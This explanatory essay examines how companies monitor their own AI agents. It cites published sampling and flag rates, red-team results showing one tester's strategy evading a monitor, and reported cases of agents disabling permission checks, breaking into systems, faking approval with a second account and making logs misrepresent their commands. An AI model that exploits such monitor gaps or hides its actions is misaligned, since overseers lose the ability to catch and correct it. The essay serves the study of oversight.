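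Fixed procedures helped more. Anthropic made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, and the quotes became more realistic. This fits Tirole's argument for rigid rules, since a required price check works the same way however hard a customer pleads. A second worker agent with a clearly separate job, making custom clothing and other merchandise, also succeeded.

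The drop in discounts cannot all be due to the manager, because Anthropic also upgraded the model, added better tools and changed the instructions, and its employees gradually tired of asking for deals. The approvals and the onion contract are stronger evidence about the manager, because they show it making the same kind of mistake as the agent it supervised.

### What Anthropic's monitors read and flag

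Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for monitors of a company's own agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's post about the company's 186-page report, lists how much of each kind of internal activity the monitors cover. One monitor reads only what the agent writes, and the other also reads the prompt.

| Internal activity | Monitor | Share read |
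|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool use, common coding software | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other programmatic use with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

Low sampling rates matter less when a violation spans many exchanges. If a monitor reads a random share *s* of an agent's exchanges, the chance that it reads at least one of the *m* exchanges in a violation is 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*m*</sup>. For a violation of ten exchanges, that chance is 94 percent at a sampling rate of 25 percent but only 2 percent at a rate of 0.2 percent. At the lower rate, the monitor would read none of a 300-exchange violation more than half the time. According to rud.is, the cybersecurity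 incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred where the sampling rate was 0.2 percent.

In Anthropic's April figures, the two monitors flagged 1.2 and 1 percent of the internal traffic they read. For the monitor that also reads prompts, a second stage discarded 95 percent of the flags. People reviewed about 50 agent runs a week in total. Anthropic describes the confirmed cases in general terms, saying that the monitoring found several of the most important dangerous actions by Mythos Preview and several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

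At these rates, the work left for human reviewers could grow quickly. If each of the company's 100 agents has 300 exchanges a day and a monitor reads them all, a 1 percent flag rate produces 300 flags a day. The second stage reduces these to 15, which leaves people 75 to review in a working week. With 1,000 agents, they would have 750 a week, fifteen times what Anthropic's staff review. The company would have to hire reviewers, group related flags or filter more strictly.

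Stricter filtering can discard real violations. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a person, probably because the second stage focused on more catastrophic risks. Anthropic planted five test transcripts in a day's traffic, and four reached human review. With only five transcripts, the true rate at which they reach review could be anywhere from under 30 percent to nearly 100 percent.

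The first stage did well on artificial attacks and worse on some realistic ones:

| Test of the monitor that reads prompts and output | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior | 100% |
| Internal transcripts chosen for reckless behavior or security risk | 5 of 7 |
| Attack strategies from a METR tester, medium effort | 7.5 of 10 |
| The same tester's best strategy | About 0% |

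The tester in the last row spent three weeks trying to beat the system, which makes the result less alarming. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models would find and use the weak points without being told about them. The defense therefore depends partly on keeping the weak points secret from the models, which is harder when agents share what they learn.

Monitoring can also fail when people don't act on correct flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026, automated checks on training tasks were flagging faulty ones faster than staff could fix or remove them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training. Anthropic has since tightened the rules for dismissing a flag. For tests in which an agent might break out, it has also added a monitor that blocks the action, ends the task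 and alerts a person.

OpenAI's published figures are harder to use. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the documentation for OpenAI's model of that name, says that the company monitors its models widely, including inside the company, and uses substantial computing power to do so. It also says that the model can evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that OpenAI's monitor flagged every transcript that employees had reported independently. This is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle cases if employees notice only the obvious ones.

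### The violations nobody found

A count of flags or confirmed cases leaves out every violation that both the monitors and the staff missed. A low count can mean that the agents behave well, that the monitor is poor or that the monitor never saw the activity. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of planted attacks that reach human reviewers, the share those reviewers escalate and how long this takes. These figures mean little unless the planted attacks resemble real ones.

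Several of Anthropic's own failures came to light by other routes:

- **Unmonitored sub-agents.** An employee's agent, working outside the monitoring system, started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. rud.is reports that staff found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.
- **Break-ins during tests.** Claude models got into real computer systems in three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the company noticed them only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI, so its confidence that it would notice serious misbehavior seems misplaced.
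- **A filter that was off.** For eleven months, a setting disabled the filters for biological risks on chats with Anthropic's contractors. It also disabled the log of what the filters would have flagged, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains. A later AI review flagged 1,197 transcripts, most of them from Anthropic's own teams, and the company found no worrying misuse in the rest.

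The contractors were people, but the third case shows how a central check can fail without anyone noticing. A company could guard against this by sending its supervisor one planted violation a day. A working supervisor that catches 90 percent of them would miss two in a row only 1 percent of the time, so two straight misses would make staff suspect a failure within days.

Peer approval can also fail unnoticed. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent on the open internet hid malicious code in a useful bug fix for a public software project. According to rud.is, it then used a second account it controlled to fake approval of the change. This is the multiple-identity attack that Douceur described.

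Sampling more transcripts would uncover some hidden violations, but agents may respond by hiding them better. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which more frequent audits deter some violations but encourage agents to conceal the others more thoroughly. In the model, audits deter violations only if the evidence survives. The model is theoretical, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack did build tools that made their records show one command while they ran another. A company should therefore keep its logs where no agent can change them.

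The most direct way to look for missed violations is to have people read transcripts that no monitor selected. Anthropic staff did some of this to check whether the Claude models that monitor and grade other Claude models were covering for those models. They spent tens of hours reading transcripts, and chose a substantial minority of them without using the models' scores. They saw few important misses and no signs of deliberate tampering. In another exercise at Anthropic, a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that researchers had turned into saboteurs and did not flag either of two harmless ones.

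Reading transcripts at random takes a lot of work when violations are rare. If people read *n* randomly chosen transcripts and find no violations, they can be about 95 percent confident that the violation rate is below 3/*n*. After 50 clean transcripts, the rate could still be as high as 6 percent. After a year of reading 50 a week, all clean, the limit would be about 0.12 percent. If 1,000 agents each produce one transcript a day, that still allows more than one violation a day on average. These limits assume that readers recognize every violation they see.
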